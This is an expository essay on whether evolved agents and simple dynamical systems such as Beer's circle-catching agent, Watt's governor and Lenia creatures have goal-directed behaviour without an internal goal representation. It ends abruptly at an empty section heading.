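# Goal-Directed Behaviour Without an Internal Goal: Evolved Agents, Coupled Dynamics and the Search for Goals in Neural Networks

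## Coupled systems, attractors and evolved neural agents

Goal-directed behaviour brings about a particular outcome from many starting points and despite disturbances. A homing pigeon flies back to its loft from unfamiliar country, and a thermostat returns a room to 20 degrees after an open window has let the cold in. The thermostat's behaviour is easy to explain, because it measures the temperature and runs the boiler whenever the reading is below the target set on its dial. Many cognitive scientists have explained the behaviour of animals and people in a similar way. They propose that the creature has an internal state that represents the outcome, and that it acts to reduce the difference between that outcome and its current situation.

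Since the 1990s Randall Beer has studied, largely at Case Western Reserve University, simulated creatures in which nobody seems able to find a part that sets the goal. A small artificial neural network controls each creature, and a process modelled on natural selection sets the strengths of its connections. Some of the creatures catch falling objects, some avoid them, and some can reach a place where they saw an object earlier. Beer explains this behaviour by how the network, body and surroundings change together over time. His critics answer either that the creatures do represent what their task requires, or that a goal is something an observer reads into the behaviour. The dispute also matters for current work on much larger networks, because some researchers look for a trained network's goal in a specific place inside it, and there may be no such place.

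Beer's argument uses the terms of dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of things that change over time. A pendulum is enough to explain most of those terms.

### States, attractors and coupling

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, defines a dynamical system as a set of times, a set of possible states, and a rule that turns the state at one time into the state at a later time. This broad definition covers planets and chemical reactions, and Beer also counts Turing machines, the abstract computers of mathematical logic, as dynamical systems.

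The state of a pendulum with friction at its pivot consists of two numbers, its angle and its velocity, which together determine how it will move next. As the pendulum swings, its state traces a path through the set of possible states, called a trajectory. Eventually the pendulum hangs still. This resting state is an attractor, meaning a state (or, in other systems, a repeating cycle of states) that the system settles into from nearby starting points and returns to after a small disturbance. The attractor's basin of attraction is the set of starting points that lead to it. For this pendulum, the basin includes nearly every combination of angle and velocity, except those that would leave it balanced upside down, where the slightest disturbance would topple it.

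The transient is the series of shrinking swings before the pendulum comes to rest. Physicists often ignore this phase, and the book *Chaos in Nature* covers only the pendulum's long-run behaviour, treating the transient as of little interest. Transients are harder to ignore in animals, because an animal's situation usually changes before its behaviour settles. Beer's best-known simulated agent, which catches falling circles and avoids falling diamonds, distinguishes the two shapes entirely during one long transient.

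*Basins of Attraction*, a page from a University of Texas physics course, describes a pendulum that a motor pushes back and forth. In one case the pendulum has two attractors, each a steady swing that repeats in time with the motor, and its starting angle and speed determine which one it ends up in. When the motor pushes weakly, there is only one attractor. A change in the number or kind of attractors as some quantity varies is called a bifurcation. For example, a plastic ruler pressed lightly at both ends stays straight, but under heavier pressure the straight shape becomes unstable and the ruler bows to one side or the other.

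Two systems are coupled when the way each one changes depends on the state of the other. If two pendulums hang from the same slack string and one starts swinging, its pull on the string moves the second, the second pulls back, and soon no one can predict either without following both. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, proposed treating an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for what the agent does. Together they form a single dynamical system, called the coupled system.

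Coupling can produce behaviour in a system that does very little by itself. In the simulated agent of *Imitation by social interaction?*, the controlling network has just one attractor when it receives no external input, and it settles there within about 1,500 time steps. During an encounter, the incoming signal keeps moving that attractor, so the network never reaches it. The network stays in its transient, where the useful activity happens. According to *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, networks produced by simulated evolution are often like this. A researcher who examined only the isolated network would find one resting state and little sign of what the agent can do.

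That leaves equifinality, which means reaching the same end state from different starting points or by different routes. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a bowl ends at the bottom, though it contains no record of where the bottom is. Every attractor produces equifinality within its basin, so equifinality is rather weak evidence for a stored goal. We can work out how weak with two imaginary agents and some arithmetic.

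### Two agents on a line

Both agents move along a line with numbered positions, and a lamp stands at position 5. Agent A has two light sensors, one unit to the left of its centre and one unit to the right. Each sensor reads 1/(1+d²), where d is its distance to the lamp. Agent A's velocity is proportional to the right reading minus the left, so it moves right when the right reading is larger. Agent B has a gauge for its own position and a stored number, 5, but no light sensors. Its velocity is proportional to 5 minus its position.

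At position 2, Agent A's right sensor is two units from the lamp and reads 1/5, while its left sensor is four units away and reads 1/17. The difference is +0.141 and the agent moves right. The other cases go the same way:

| Lamp at | Agent at | Left reading | Right reading | Agent A: right minus left | Agent B: 5 minus position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.059 | 0.200 | +0.141 | +3 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
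| 5 | 8 | 0.200 | 0.059 | −0.141 | −3 |
| 9 | 5 | 0.038 | 0.100 | +0.062 | 0 |

With the lamp at 5, both agents come to rest at 5 wherever they start. For Agent A, algebra proves this for every starting point. If u is the lamp's position minus the agent's, the difference between the readings is 4u/(u⁴+4), which always has the same sign as u. Agent A therefore moves towards the lamp from either side and any distance, so the lamp's position is its only attractor and the whole line is the basin. Agent A's speed depends on the same difference, so it is fastest a little over one unit from the lamp and barely moves at twenty units, where the difference is only 0.0005. Agent B moves faster the further it is from the lamp.

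Close to the lamp, u⁴ is negligible and the difference is very nearly u. Agent A's velocity is then proportional to the lamp's position minus its own, which is Agent B's rule with the lamp's position in place of the stored 5. If the lamp were at 5, an observer who saw the two agents only near it could not tell them apart.

He could tell the agents apart by intervening. If he moved the lamp to 9, Agent A, resting at 5, would get a sensor difference of +0.062 and move toward the lamp, while Agent B would stay where it was. If he instead left the lamp at 5 and overwrote Agent B's stored 5 with a 2, Agent B would travel to 2. No number in Agent A sets its destination this way. Adding a constant to its sensor difference would make it stop to one side of the lamp, at most about 1.07 units away, but that resting place would still move with the lamp.

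Agent B, like the thermostat, contains a comparator, a part that subtracts a measured value from a stored target and passes on the difference. Agent A instead subtracts one sensor measurement from another, and its destination depends on where the lamp is. The two sides of the debate disagree, among other things, about whether this subtraction also counts as a comparator, with zero as its tacit target.

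### A neuron that remembers

Neither agent keeps any trace of its past, beyond the position it has arrived at. The networks in Beer's agents do. They are continuous-time recurrent neural networks, or CTRNNs: "recurrent" because the connections run in loops, so that a neuron's activity can come back to it, and "continuous-time" because the activity changes smoothly and not in one jump per input. Each neuron i obeys the equation

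$$\tau_i \frac{ds_i}{dt} = -s_i + \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ji}\,\sigma\big(g_j(s_j+\theta_j)\big) + I_i$$

Here s_i is the neuron's state, and ds_i/dt is the rate at which it changes. The time constant τ_i sets how slowly the state changes, with larger values giving slower change. The term −s_i is a leak that draws the state back towards zero when nothing else acts on it. The sum adds the weighted outputs of all N neurons, including neuron i itself. The weight w_ji is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i, and a negative weight makes the connection inhibitory. The function σ(x) = 1/(1+e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which is the output of neuron j. The bias θ_j shifts the point at which that output reaches one half, and the gain g_j sets how steeply it rises there. I_i is input from outside the network, usually from a sensor. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* (2013)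 interprets the state as a cell's electrical potential and σ as its firing rate, though the resemblance to real neurons is loose.

A single such neuron can hold a memory. With a self-connection of strength 8, a bias of −4, a gain of 1 and no input, it has equilibria where s = 8σ(s−4), at about 0.17, exactly 4 and about 7.83. The middle one is unstable. If the state is slightly above 4, the neuron excites itself by more than it leaks and the state climbs to 7.83, and if it is slightly below, it falls to 0.17. The two outer values are attractors, and 4 is the boundary between their basins.

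Suppose the neuron sits at 0.17 and an input of 2 arrives. If the input lasts for one time constant, the state rises but stays below 2, then falls back when the input stops. If the input lasts for four time constants, the state has passed 4 when the input ends, and it continues to 7.83 and stays there, so it still reflects the input long afterwards. An input of −2 over the same period resets the neuron.

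If the weight of its self-connection is below 4, the neuron has one attractor whatever its bias and steady input, so it cannot store anything in this way. Raising the weight past 4, with a suitable bias, produces a bifurcation that makes memory possible. Brains may do something related with populations of cells. *From Parametric Representation to Dynamical System*, a review of research on the motor cortex, cites recent evidence that separate attractors support short-term memory in mice planning a movement.

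### Selection by behaviour alone

A person can set the parameters of a single neuron by hand, but not those of a network with a dozen neurons and perhaps a hundred parameters. Setting them by hand would also defeat the purpose, because a designer who expects a goal inside the agent will tend to build one in. Beer and his colleagues therefore use an evolutionary algorithm to set the parameters.

Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer describe a typical example in *May We Have Your Attention*. Their agent is a circle that slides left and right at the bottom of a simulated world. It has nine distance sensors pointing upwards, and its task is to catch two objects that fall at different speeds. The algorithm starts with 100 networks with random parameters between −1 and 1. Each network controls the agent through thirty trials, and the score for a trial is 200 minus the agent's distance from the two objects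 as each one lands. The two best networks pass unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm fills the other places with mutated copies of parent networks, favouring high-ranked networks as parents. Each mutation shifts all the parameters by a random amount in a random direction. The process runs for 9,000 generations, with harder trials gradually replacing those that the best agent already handles well.

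The score depends only on where the agent ended up. No term rewards a neuron that tracks the object or penalises a tangled network. The scoring program contains a description of success, but the network receives only its sensor readings, never its score. Selecting an agent for catching things therefore leaves open whether anything inside it represents catching them. Beer makes the related point that the algorithm altered only the network's parameters in his circle-catcher, but selected for a property of the whole coupled system, the distance between agent and object at the end of a trial.

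Networks with different wiring can achieve the same score. In *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents Integrating Vision, Locomotion*, Gallagher and Beer evolved a one-legged agent that had to walk to the spot where an object would land. They ran the search five times, and each run took about five days on a workstation of the period. Progress was similar in each run, with early agents catching only objects that fell close to them and later ones catching objects further and further away. The best agent from each run had a mechanism that made the leg swing and a way of switching it to stepping, but the agents varied greatly in which sensors had any effect and how the interneurons did the switching. Four of them stood and swung their leg while waiting for an object, and one paced up and down.

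Selection also does little to correct failures in situations that rarely occur in the trials. The best agent that Goldenberg and colleagues evolved caught both objects in 99% of 100,000 random trials. But it caught both in only 20% of the trials where the faster object overtook the slower one while the two were too far apart for the agent to see both. It appears to have followed whichever object was closer once it could no longer keep both in view, a rule that almost always works because these overtaking trials make up only about 0.1% of the total. The goal "catch both objects" therefore describes the agent's behaviour well, but its mechanism less well.

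### What makes a behaviour minimally cognitive

Beer wants these agents to show minimally cognitive behaviour, which he defines as the simplest behaviour that raises questions of genuine cognitive interest. In a talk abstract, *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, Beer (2002) conceded that "interest" is somewhat subjective. He offered two properties that usually accompany it, the sophistication of the behaviour and the degree to which it is disconnected from what the agent senses at that moment. Agent A would do badly on both counts, while an agent that must reach an object it can no longer see would do better.

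Beer kept his agents simple because, he argued, researchers cannot currently measure brain, body and environment together in full in any animal, whereas a simulation exposes every variable. He compared his agents to the frictionless planes of elementary physics, which are useful even though they do not exist. Brancazio and Meyer (2023), in *Minimal model explanations of cognition*, caution that other authors use "minimal cognition" for the lowest threshold at which something counts as a mind, but Beer's method does not claim that its agents reach that threshold. They think a model can teach something about cognition without being cognitive itself. Their example is a self-propelled oil droplet that moves along a chemical gradient much as a bacterium does. Such a droplet can show that a behaviour which seemed to require internal representations can occur without them.

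### Internal state, representation and goal representation

Behaviourists tried to explain behaviour by the present stimulus, but they could not account for much of what people do, such as planning for an absent friend's visit. Cognitive scientists explained such cases with internal representations, which could guide behaviour when the thing represented was out of reach. Beer objects that acting on more than the present stimulus requires only internal state, meaning any inner condition that changes and affects what the agent does next. The remembering neuron has internal state, but so do a battery and a rock still warm from the afternoon sun.

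A representation is a more specific kind of internal state, one that stands in for something and that the system uses as a stand-in. Beer describes the traditional notion similarly, as a state that has a coherent meaning and plays a direct causal part in the machinery. If a flash of light supplies the input that switches the neuron to 7.83, the neuron's high state is a trace of the flash, but calling it a representation adds little if nothing depends on it. If the neuron is connected to a motor so that the agent stays under cover for as long as the neuron's output is high, the trace controls the agent's behaviour in place of the flash, and someone who believes in representations has a case. Beer is reluctant to use the word so freely. He argues that if it covers every internal state that correlates with something outside, the theory that minds compute over representations "loses its empirical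 force". Such correlations are common, and they can be ambiguous, since quite different stimuli may put a network into the same state.

A goal representation is narrower still, because it must stand for an end state and steer behaviour towards it. The neuron that registers the flash represents, if anything, a past event. An agent might therefore represent where things are and what has happened without having a goal representation. One could even describe Agent A this way, by saying that its sensor difference represents which side the lamp is on. The stored 5 in Agent B is a goal representation on any reading, because it stands for the place where the agent will stop and causes the agent to go there. Beer accepts the term for cases like this. If researchers can reliably identify internal configurations that it is useful to describe as re-presenting an agent's goals, he writes, "then 'representation'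 it is".

A dynamical system can still store a goal. Suppose the remembering neuron replaces the fixed 5 in Agent B, so that the agent's velocity is proportional to the neuron's state minus the agent's position. The agent now travels to 0.17 or to 7.83, depending on which attractor the neuron is in, and a long enough pulse of input sends it from one place to the other. This agent has a goal representation and a comparator that acts on it, and the whole device is an ordinary dynamical system with two attractors. Beer himself says in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak on its own to be a scientific theory of anything. Evolution could in principle have produced a device like this inside one of his agents, but only an analysis of the particular network can settle whether it did.

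## The view that purpose lies in the coupling of agent and environment

A dynamical system can store a goal, but dynamicists (cognitive scientists who share Beer's outlook) think animals seldom need to. In their view, behaviour that looks purposeful comes from an agent and its surroundings acting on each other, so a researcher who looks for a purpose inside the agent is examining only part of what produces the behaviour.

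### Behaviour as the course of the whole system

Beer's 1995 paper gives the agent and its environment one equation each:

$$\frac{dx_A}{dt}=A\big(x_A;\,S(x_E)\big)\qquad\qquad \frac{dx_E}{dt}=E\big(x_E;\,M(x_A)\big)$$

Here x_A is the state of the agent, x_E is the state of the environment, and A and E are the laws by which they change. The function S turns the environment's state into an effect on the agent through its senses, and M turns the agent's state into an effect on the environment through its movements. For an agent that catches falling objects, x_A would be the states of its neurons and x_E the object's position relative to its body. The two systems are coupled because each state appears in the other's equation.

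On this account, an agent's behaviour is a trajectory of the coupled system, and Beer writes that it "cannot properly be attributed to any one component in isolation". Agent A, for example, finds a lamp by comparing the light on its two sides. If the lamp stands somewhere on the line, Agent A travels to it and stops. If the lamp is instead mounted on a pole that sticks out two units to the right of Agent A's body, the sensor difference is always 0.4, and Agent A moves right at a constant speed for ever. Its wiring is the same in both worlds, but only the first has a place for it to stop, so "it goes to the lamp and stays there" is true of Agent A together with a certain kind of world.

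Beer treats purpose in much the same way. He describes an agent as fitted to its environment when the trajectories of the coupled system satisfy a given constraint. For a foraging animal, the constraint might be that its energy reserves never run out. A thermostat's dial helps cause the room to warm, but a constraint of this kind causes nothing. It is a condition that some courses of events meet and others don't, and no part of the animal has to contain it. Natural selection has kept the animals whose lives met it.

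Behavioral dynamics, a framework for human movement, has the same structure. *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006) develops the framework, in which attractors correspond to stable solutions of a task, repellers (states the system moves away from) to situations the person avoids, and bifurcations to switches from one behaviour to another. For someone crossing a room, the direction of the door would be an attractor and the direction of a chair in the way a repeller. Kelso (2016) extends the idea to the origin of agency in infants. His proposal draws on experiments in which a ribbon ties a baby's foot to a mobile above the cot, and after some time the baby begins to kick much more. Kelso models the change as a sudden transition in a coupled system whose variables span the baby and its surroundings. The model fits a jump in kicking, but it does not rule out that the baby has also formed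 some internal state that stands for the moving mobile.

Keijzer (1998), in *Doing Without Representations Which Specify What To Do*, concedes that behaviour aimed at the future is the hard case for all these accounts. A swallow, for example, gathers mud for a nest that does not exist yet. Keijzer draws an analogy with embryos, in which locally interacting cells build a hand although no cell contains a plan of the finished hand. The analogy leaves open whether nervous systems work in the same way.

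Critics argue more generally that dynamicists mistake things that affect a mind for parts of it, an alleged error usually called the coupling-constitution fallacy. *The Dynamically Extended Mind* answers with a model of two agents that hear each other as they move. A smooth system with fewer than three variables cannot behave chaotically unless something outside drives it, yet during the encounter the agents' networks show activity that is mathematically impossible for them alone. However, Beer had already made a two-neuron network chaotic with a simple oscillating input, and nobody would count the source of that input as part of the network. The paper therefore adds a criterion: a process belongs to the system only if it both enables and depends on another process in the system. The two agents meet this criterion, but the oscillating input does not.

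The criterion seems reasonable, but it is a definition, and the chaos does not establish it. It may also be broader than dynamicists want. A thermostat and its room depend on each other too, yet the thermostat has a target set on its dial. Coupling alone therefore doesn't settle whether a system stores a goal. To go further, dynamicists need a coupled system that achieves something without any part of it storing a target as the dial does.

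### The centrifugal governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered such a system in his 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* Early steam engines drove factory machinery through a flywheel, which had to turn at a steady speed even as the steam pressure and load changed. Someone had to adjust the throttle valve constantly. Van Gelder asked readers to imagine two machines that could do this job.

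The one he called computational follows a list of steps. It measures the flywheel's speed and compares it with the desired speed. If they match, it starts again. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates how much the pressure should change, calculates the valve adjustment needed, makes the adjustment, and starts again.

James Watt's governor, from the late eighteenth century, has no such list. A vertical spindle, geared to the flywheel, carries two hinged arms with a metal ball at the end of each. As the spindle turns faster, the balls swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage from the arms closes the valve. As it slows, the balls sink and the valve opens. If s is the speed of the spindle, θ the angle of the arms from the vertical, l their length, g the acceleration due to gravity and r the friction at the hinge, the arms obey

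$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}=s^2\cos\theta\,\sin\theta-\frac{g}{l}\sin\theta-r\,\frac{d\theta}{dt}$$

The first term on the right is the outward push from the rotation, the second is gravity and the third is friction. At a steady speed the arms settle at the angle θ where cos θ = g/(l s²). With arms half a metre long, this angle is 38 degrees when the spindle turns at 5 radians per second and 57 degrees at 6. Below about 4.4 radians per second, or 42 turns a minute, the arms hang straight down.

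The blog post *What else could it be?* (2010), written by a researcher sympathetic to van Gelder, presents his argument as a choice between two kinds of solution to one problem. The computational governor represents the speed because it produces a number for it and calculates with that number. Van Gelder denied that the centrifugal governor does anything similar. He granted that the arm angle rises and falls with the speed, but he thought representation required more than correlation, and this correlation holds only when the speed is steady. If the spindle jumps from 5 to 6 radians per second, the heavy arms take time to rise, passing through every angle from 38 to 57 degrees while the speed is already 6. The arms and the speed also continuously change each other, and van Gelder held that "representation" is too simple a word for that relation, which the pair of coupled equations describes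 fully.

Van Gelder used the governor to show that a task which seems to call for measuring, comparing and calculating may need none of them, though he did not claim that a governor thinks. In *The dynamical hypothesis in cognitive science* (1998), he made the general claim that cognitive agents are dynamical systems, and proposed it as a founding principle for the science of the mind, much as the germ theory was for medicine. Even allies found this too sweeping. Beer argues that dynamical approaches are too rich and varied to fit under a single hypothesis.

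### Bechtel's reply

The philosopher William Bechtel answered van Gelder in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (1998). For Bechtel, a representation stands in for something so that another part of the system can use it. He argued that Watt needed the governor's arms because a valve cannot respond directly to the turning of a flywheel. The arms convert the speed into a position, which a linkage can pass on to the valve. The arm angle therefore carries information about the speed to a part that uses it. It still represents the speed even though the arms respond with a delay, just as a petrol gauge with a sticky needle still represents the level in the tank.

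*Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015) acknowledges that its author, who had praised the governor argument for years, may have changed sides on part of it after reading Bechtel's argument.

Dynamicists can reply that the label adds nothing, since the two equations already predict everything the engine will do without calling θ a representation of s. They can also repeat Beer's complaint that a word which covers every useful correlation explains little. But the label helps explain why, if someone jams the arms at 38 degrees, the valve stays where it is however fast the engine runs. The arms normally inform the valve about the speed, and jammed arms cannot. Control engineers routinely think of the device this way, and *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* treats it as a paradigm of feedback control, with a causal model of its parts. Bechtel seems to have the better case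 on the narrow question of whether the arm angle stands for the speed.

But the arms stand for the engine's current speed, like the thermometer in a thermostat, whereas a goal would correspond to the dial. The computational governor has such a goal, since its second step uses a number for the desired speed. In Watt's governor, the running speed depends on the gearing, the length of the arms, the linkage between the arms and the valve, and the load. When a mill owner connects more looms, the engine needs more steam, so the valve must stay further open. This requires the arms to settle lower, which they do only if the engine runs more slowly. The linkage is therefore a poor candidate for a stored target, even though an engineer can raise the running speed by altering it, because the same linkage gives different speeds under different loads. Van Gelder's contrast between the two machines thus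 holds up better for goals than for measurements, which he and Bechtel mostly argued about.

### Whether Agent A contains a comparator

A similar but simpler question arises for Agent A. An opponent of the dynamicists may say that the agent subtracts its two sensor readings to find how far it is from a target of zero, and so has a comparator like any thermostat.

Any resting state can be described as the result of comparing some quantity with a target. A marble at the bottom of a bowl has stopped where the slope is zero, and one could say that it compares the slope with a target of zero. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) redescribes the centrifugal governor in a similar way. It derives the governor's behaviour from active inference, a theory on which agents act to reduce the error in their predictions, and in the resulting equations the governor appears to predict the steam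 engine. It concludes that the predictive model is a description available to an observer and need not be anything inside the governor. If even the governor, which is often cited as a counterexample to internal models, can be described as having one, such a description is weak evidence that a system contains a model.

A more informative test is to treat the zero as a setting and change it. If we add a constant of 0.5 to Agent A's sensor difference, the agent comes to rest about half a unit to the right of the lamp, which looks like a new target. But if it starts more than about 1.8 units to the right of the lamp, the light is too faint to outweigh the constant, and the agent drives away and never comes back. Agent B will reach whatever position is stored in it from anywhere on the line.

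So Agent A's subtraction is not a comparator in the sense used here, because neither of the quantities it subtracts is a stored target. Agent A would come closer to having a stored target if another part of the agent could vary the added constant, so that the agent sometimes stopped beside the lamp and sometimes at it. The constant would then be an internal state that set the destination relative to the lamp, within the narrow range where it works. The line between the two kinds of agent is probably not sharp, and there is no reason to expect evolved agents to fall clearly on one side of it.

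### The swinging agent

Agent A has no memory and the governor regulates a single number. A model of a child on a swing, which Thorniley and Husbands published in 2013, has an agent and an environment that are both in constant motion. Pak, Le Thien and Agostino (2025), in *Analysis of a Spatialized Brain-Body-Environment System*, set out its five equations and analysed them afresh:

$$\begin{aligned}
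\dot\theta&=\omega\\
\dot\omega&=-\frac{g}{1+r}\sin\theta-b\,\omega\\
\dot r&=v\\
\dot v&=\frac{u}{1+r^2}+g\cos\theta+(1+r)\,\omega^2-k\,r-c\,v\\
\dot u&=\phi\,\big(A\tanh(\rho v)-u\big)
\end{aligned}$$

A dot means a rate of change. The environment is the swing, described by its angle θ from the vertical and its angular velocity ω. The agent is a weight on a spring at the end of the swing's rod. Its body has stretched by r and is stretching at speed v, and u is the force from its nervous system. Gravity is g, b sets the friction that slows the swing, and k and c are the stiffness and damping of the body.

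The swing affects the agent only by pulling on its body, through the terms g cos θ and (1+r)ω². The agent affects the swing only by changing its own length, which changes the pull of gravity in the second equation. Its only sensory signal is v, the speed of its own stretching, and it has no sensor for the angle of the swing. When its body lengthens, u builds up to lengthen it further, and when it shortens, u pulls it in. The parameter A sets how strongly the signal drives the force.

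As A rises from zero, the model passes through three regimes. At low values every motion dies out and the swing hangs still. At higher values it swings back and forth with a fixed amplitude and period, and at still higher values it moves erratically and loops over the top. Pak and colleagues found a single resting state in the first regime and followed it numerically as A increased, until it became unstable at a Hopf bifurcation, where a resting state gives way to a cycle. They take this point as the boundary between stillness and swinging.

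The paper gives no value for this threshold, but it can be calculated from the equations. Close to rest, cos θ and ω² hardly vary, so the equations for r, v and u can be treated as independent of the swing's motion. With the published parameter values (g = 9.81, k = 100, c = 20, φ = 20, ρ = 2), these three equations become unstable when A passes about 11.4. At that point the length of the agent's body starts to oscillate, but small sideways motions of the swing still die away. If the swing hangs perfectly still, the agent can bob up and down indefinitely without moving it. The agent needs some sideways motion to begin with, which the simulations provide by starting with the swing upside down.

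Once the swing has settled into its regular motion, a small push alters it only for a while, as one would expect if the agent aimed at a certain amplitude. Yet none of the five variables is an amplitude. The amplitude is the furthest angle that θ reaches in a cycle, and it results from A, gravity, friction and the agent's stiffness together. Changing A changes how the agent swings, but this does not make A a stored goal. If a rusty pivot increased the friction, the same A would generally produce a different swing, whereas a thermostat set to 20 degrees still aims at 20 degrees in a draughtier house.

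The route to chaos is an even clearer example of how little we can learn from the agent's rule alone. As A increases, the regular swing undergoes a period-doubling bifurcation, in which a cycle that used to repeat after one round repeats only after two. The period doubles again to four rounds, then eight, and so on, at values of A that are closer and closer together, until the motion never repeats. At the first doubling, a second stable cycle appears, in which the swing goes right round the top. Two children with the same nervous system might then behave quite differently because one started with a gentle push and the other with a hard one.

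Pak and colleagues also replaced the single value u with a string of neural tissue along which activity spreads. The same three regimes appeared, although the more readily activity spread along the string, the larger A had to be to set the agent going. This suggests that the result does not depend on representing the nervous system as a single number. The agent's purpose is still modest, because the agent is no worse off if it swings less high, and it has no other aim that swinging could help or hinder.

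### Goals as attractors

If steady swinging counts as pursuing a goal, a goal could simply be an attractor, as Francis Heylighen proposes in *The meaning and origin of goal-directedness* (2023). He counts a system as goal-directed to the extent that it stays in its basin of attraction when disturbed. From this he derives the features that older writers had listed as signs of purpose. Every basin of attraction has equifinality, since different starting states lead to the same attractor. Persistence follows because the system resumes its course after an interruption, and plasticity because it can arrive by different routes. In concerted action, many parts contribute to one result.

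The definition is exact, and it makes goal-directedness a matter of degree. It also applies to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back whichever way someone pushes it. Heylighen wrote that the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness", so he restricted his definition to systems far from equilibrium. Such systems, including flames and living cells, last only as long as energy or matter flows through them. A system at equilibrium needs no supply of energy to stay as it is.

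Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, tested his idea on creatures in Lenia, a computer world made of a grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell's value rises or falls depending on a weighted average of the cells around it. The creatures are compact blobs that this rule produces from some starting patterns, and they hold their shape as they glide across the grid. The researchers covered parts of the grid so that no information could reach a creature from there, and placed four kinds of creature in ten such environments, facing each of 360 directions in turn.

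Three of the four kinds tended to turn away from the covered regions or skirt them, and the fourth usually died on contact. The researchers named this behaviour agnosiophobia, meaning fear of the unknown, but they found no mechanism for fear or for detecting danger. They then covered a three-by-three patch of cells at every point on each creature's body. Damage to one side turned a creature towards the other, and the spots that caused the sharpest turns were next to those where damage was fatal. In dynamical terms, a disturbance that nearly drives the creature out of its basin of attraction sends it on a long, distorted path back to its normal shape, and it may recover facing another way.

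The creature always returns to the same shape but may end up with a different heading, which Cool and colleagues call partial equifinality. This freedom to change heading lets the creature escape, and a ball in a bowl has nothing comparable. Cool and colleagues add that a creature turned away from danger by luck in its makeup and could equally have turned towards it, since nobody designed or bred these creatures to avoid anything.

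Heylighen's restriction excludes Lenia's creatures because Lenia has no energy. Cool and colleagues object that these creatures meet most of the classic criteria. The same objection applies to Beer's simulated agents, whose equations include no energy supply. Taken literally, the restriction would exclude the agents whose behaviour dynamicists most want to explain. Heylighen could answer that a physical copy of such an agent would need a battery. It would, but then the purposefulness of the behaviour depends on something that plays no part in explaining it.

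The restriction also includes too many systems. A candle flame regains its shape after a draught, and so does a whirlpool over a plughole after someone stirs the water. Both are far from equilibrium, but few people would say that either has a goal. In *A Process-Based Model for an Interactive Ontology*, the philosopher Richard Campbell draws the same line between systems that sit in an energy well, as the ball does, and systems far from equilibrium, but he treats it as an early step. He goes on to ask whether a system maintains itself and whether it can detect its own errors. The swinging agent gives Heylighen some support. It hangs at equilibrium when A is low and needs a constant supply of force to keep swinging when A is high, and only the swinging looks like doing something. Still, the restriction excludes the ball without identifying what it lacks.

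Cool and colleagues would rather put the ball at the bottom of a scale that rises with the complexity of a system's attractors and basins. This seems the more promising direction, because their creatures differ from the ball in the variety of ways they can recover. Cool and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet have such a measure.

Beer's agents pose a further difficulty for any definition based on attractors, because a trial can end while the agent is still in a transient. His constraint on trajectories avoids this difficulty, since a trajectory can satisfy a constraint without ever settling. But the constraint approach has its own version of the ball problem. A ball satisfies the constraint of ending up at the bottom of the bowl. Any system satisfies many constraints, and the equations do not determine which of them is its purpose.

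## How Beer's evolved agent catches circles and avoids diamonds

In his best-known experiment, Beer chose which constraint counts as the purpose, so nobody has to guess it. When a falling object reaches the agent's level, the agent should be directly underneath it if it is a circle and well clear of it if it is a diamond. Beer first reported agents that could do this in 1996. His 2003 paper explains the behaviour of the best of them at three levels: the coupled system as a whole, the effects of agent and object on each other, and the neurons. Clark, in *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, a commentary on the paper, called it "a tour de force of detailed dynamical modeling".

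### The task and the network

The agent is a circle 30 units across that slides left and right along the floor of its simulated world at up to 5 units per unit of time. One object at a time falls towards it at a constant 3 units per unit of time, starting up to 50 units to its left or right. The falling circles are also 30 units across. The diamonds are squares with sides of 30 units that stand on one corner, so they are 42.4 units wide.

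The agent's eye consists of seven rays that fan out upwards over an angle of 30 degrees. When an object crosses a ray, the neuron attached to that ray receives an input that is larger the closer the object is. This gives the agent a very coarse picture. From 150 units away, a circle spans about 11 degrees and a diamond about 16. If the rays are evenly spaced, they are five degrees apart, so the two shapes differ by roughly one ray.

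The seven sensory neurons connect to five interneurons, which connect to two motor neurons. The interneurons also connect to one another and to themselves. All fourteen neurons follow the CTRNN equation, so their states take time to respond to a new input. The agent's velocity is proportional to the difference between the two motor outputs. Beer required the left half of the network to mirror the right half, which leaves 47 parameters to evolve, by a count from his equations.

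He scored each candidate network on 24 trials with evenly spaced starting positions. A circle trial scored 1 − d and a diamond trial scored d, where d is the horizontal distance between the centres of agent and object when the object arrives. This only makes sense if d runs from 0 to 1. Vasu and Izquierdo (2017), in *Evolution and Analysis of Embodied Spiking Neural Networks Reveals Task-Specific Clusters*, used the same formula in a version of the task with lines in place of diamonds. They capped the distance at 45 units and then rescaled it, so an agent got full marks for avoiding an object only if it ended at least 45 units away.

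Beer ran the search fourteen times with small variations, and seven runs produced an agent that averaged more than 90%. The best agent, which appeared after 80 generations, averaged 99.83% on the 24 trials and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. Most of its failures with circles came from two bands of starting positions between those of the 24 trials, where it was never tested during evolution.

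The agent also failed in a few very narrow bands close to the centre line. It must catch a diamond that starts exactly above it, because the two halves of the network then receive identical inputs, the two motor outputs are equal, and the agent cannot move. The same symmetry explains why a caught circle ends up directly overhead and not ten units to the left. A centred object produces no movement, so no part of the network needs to store "directly underneath" as a destination. Evolution had to determine whether an agent slightly off centre would return to the midline or move away from it.

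### Scanning, then catching or fleeing

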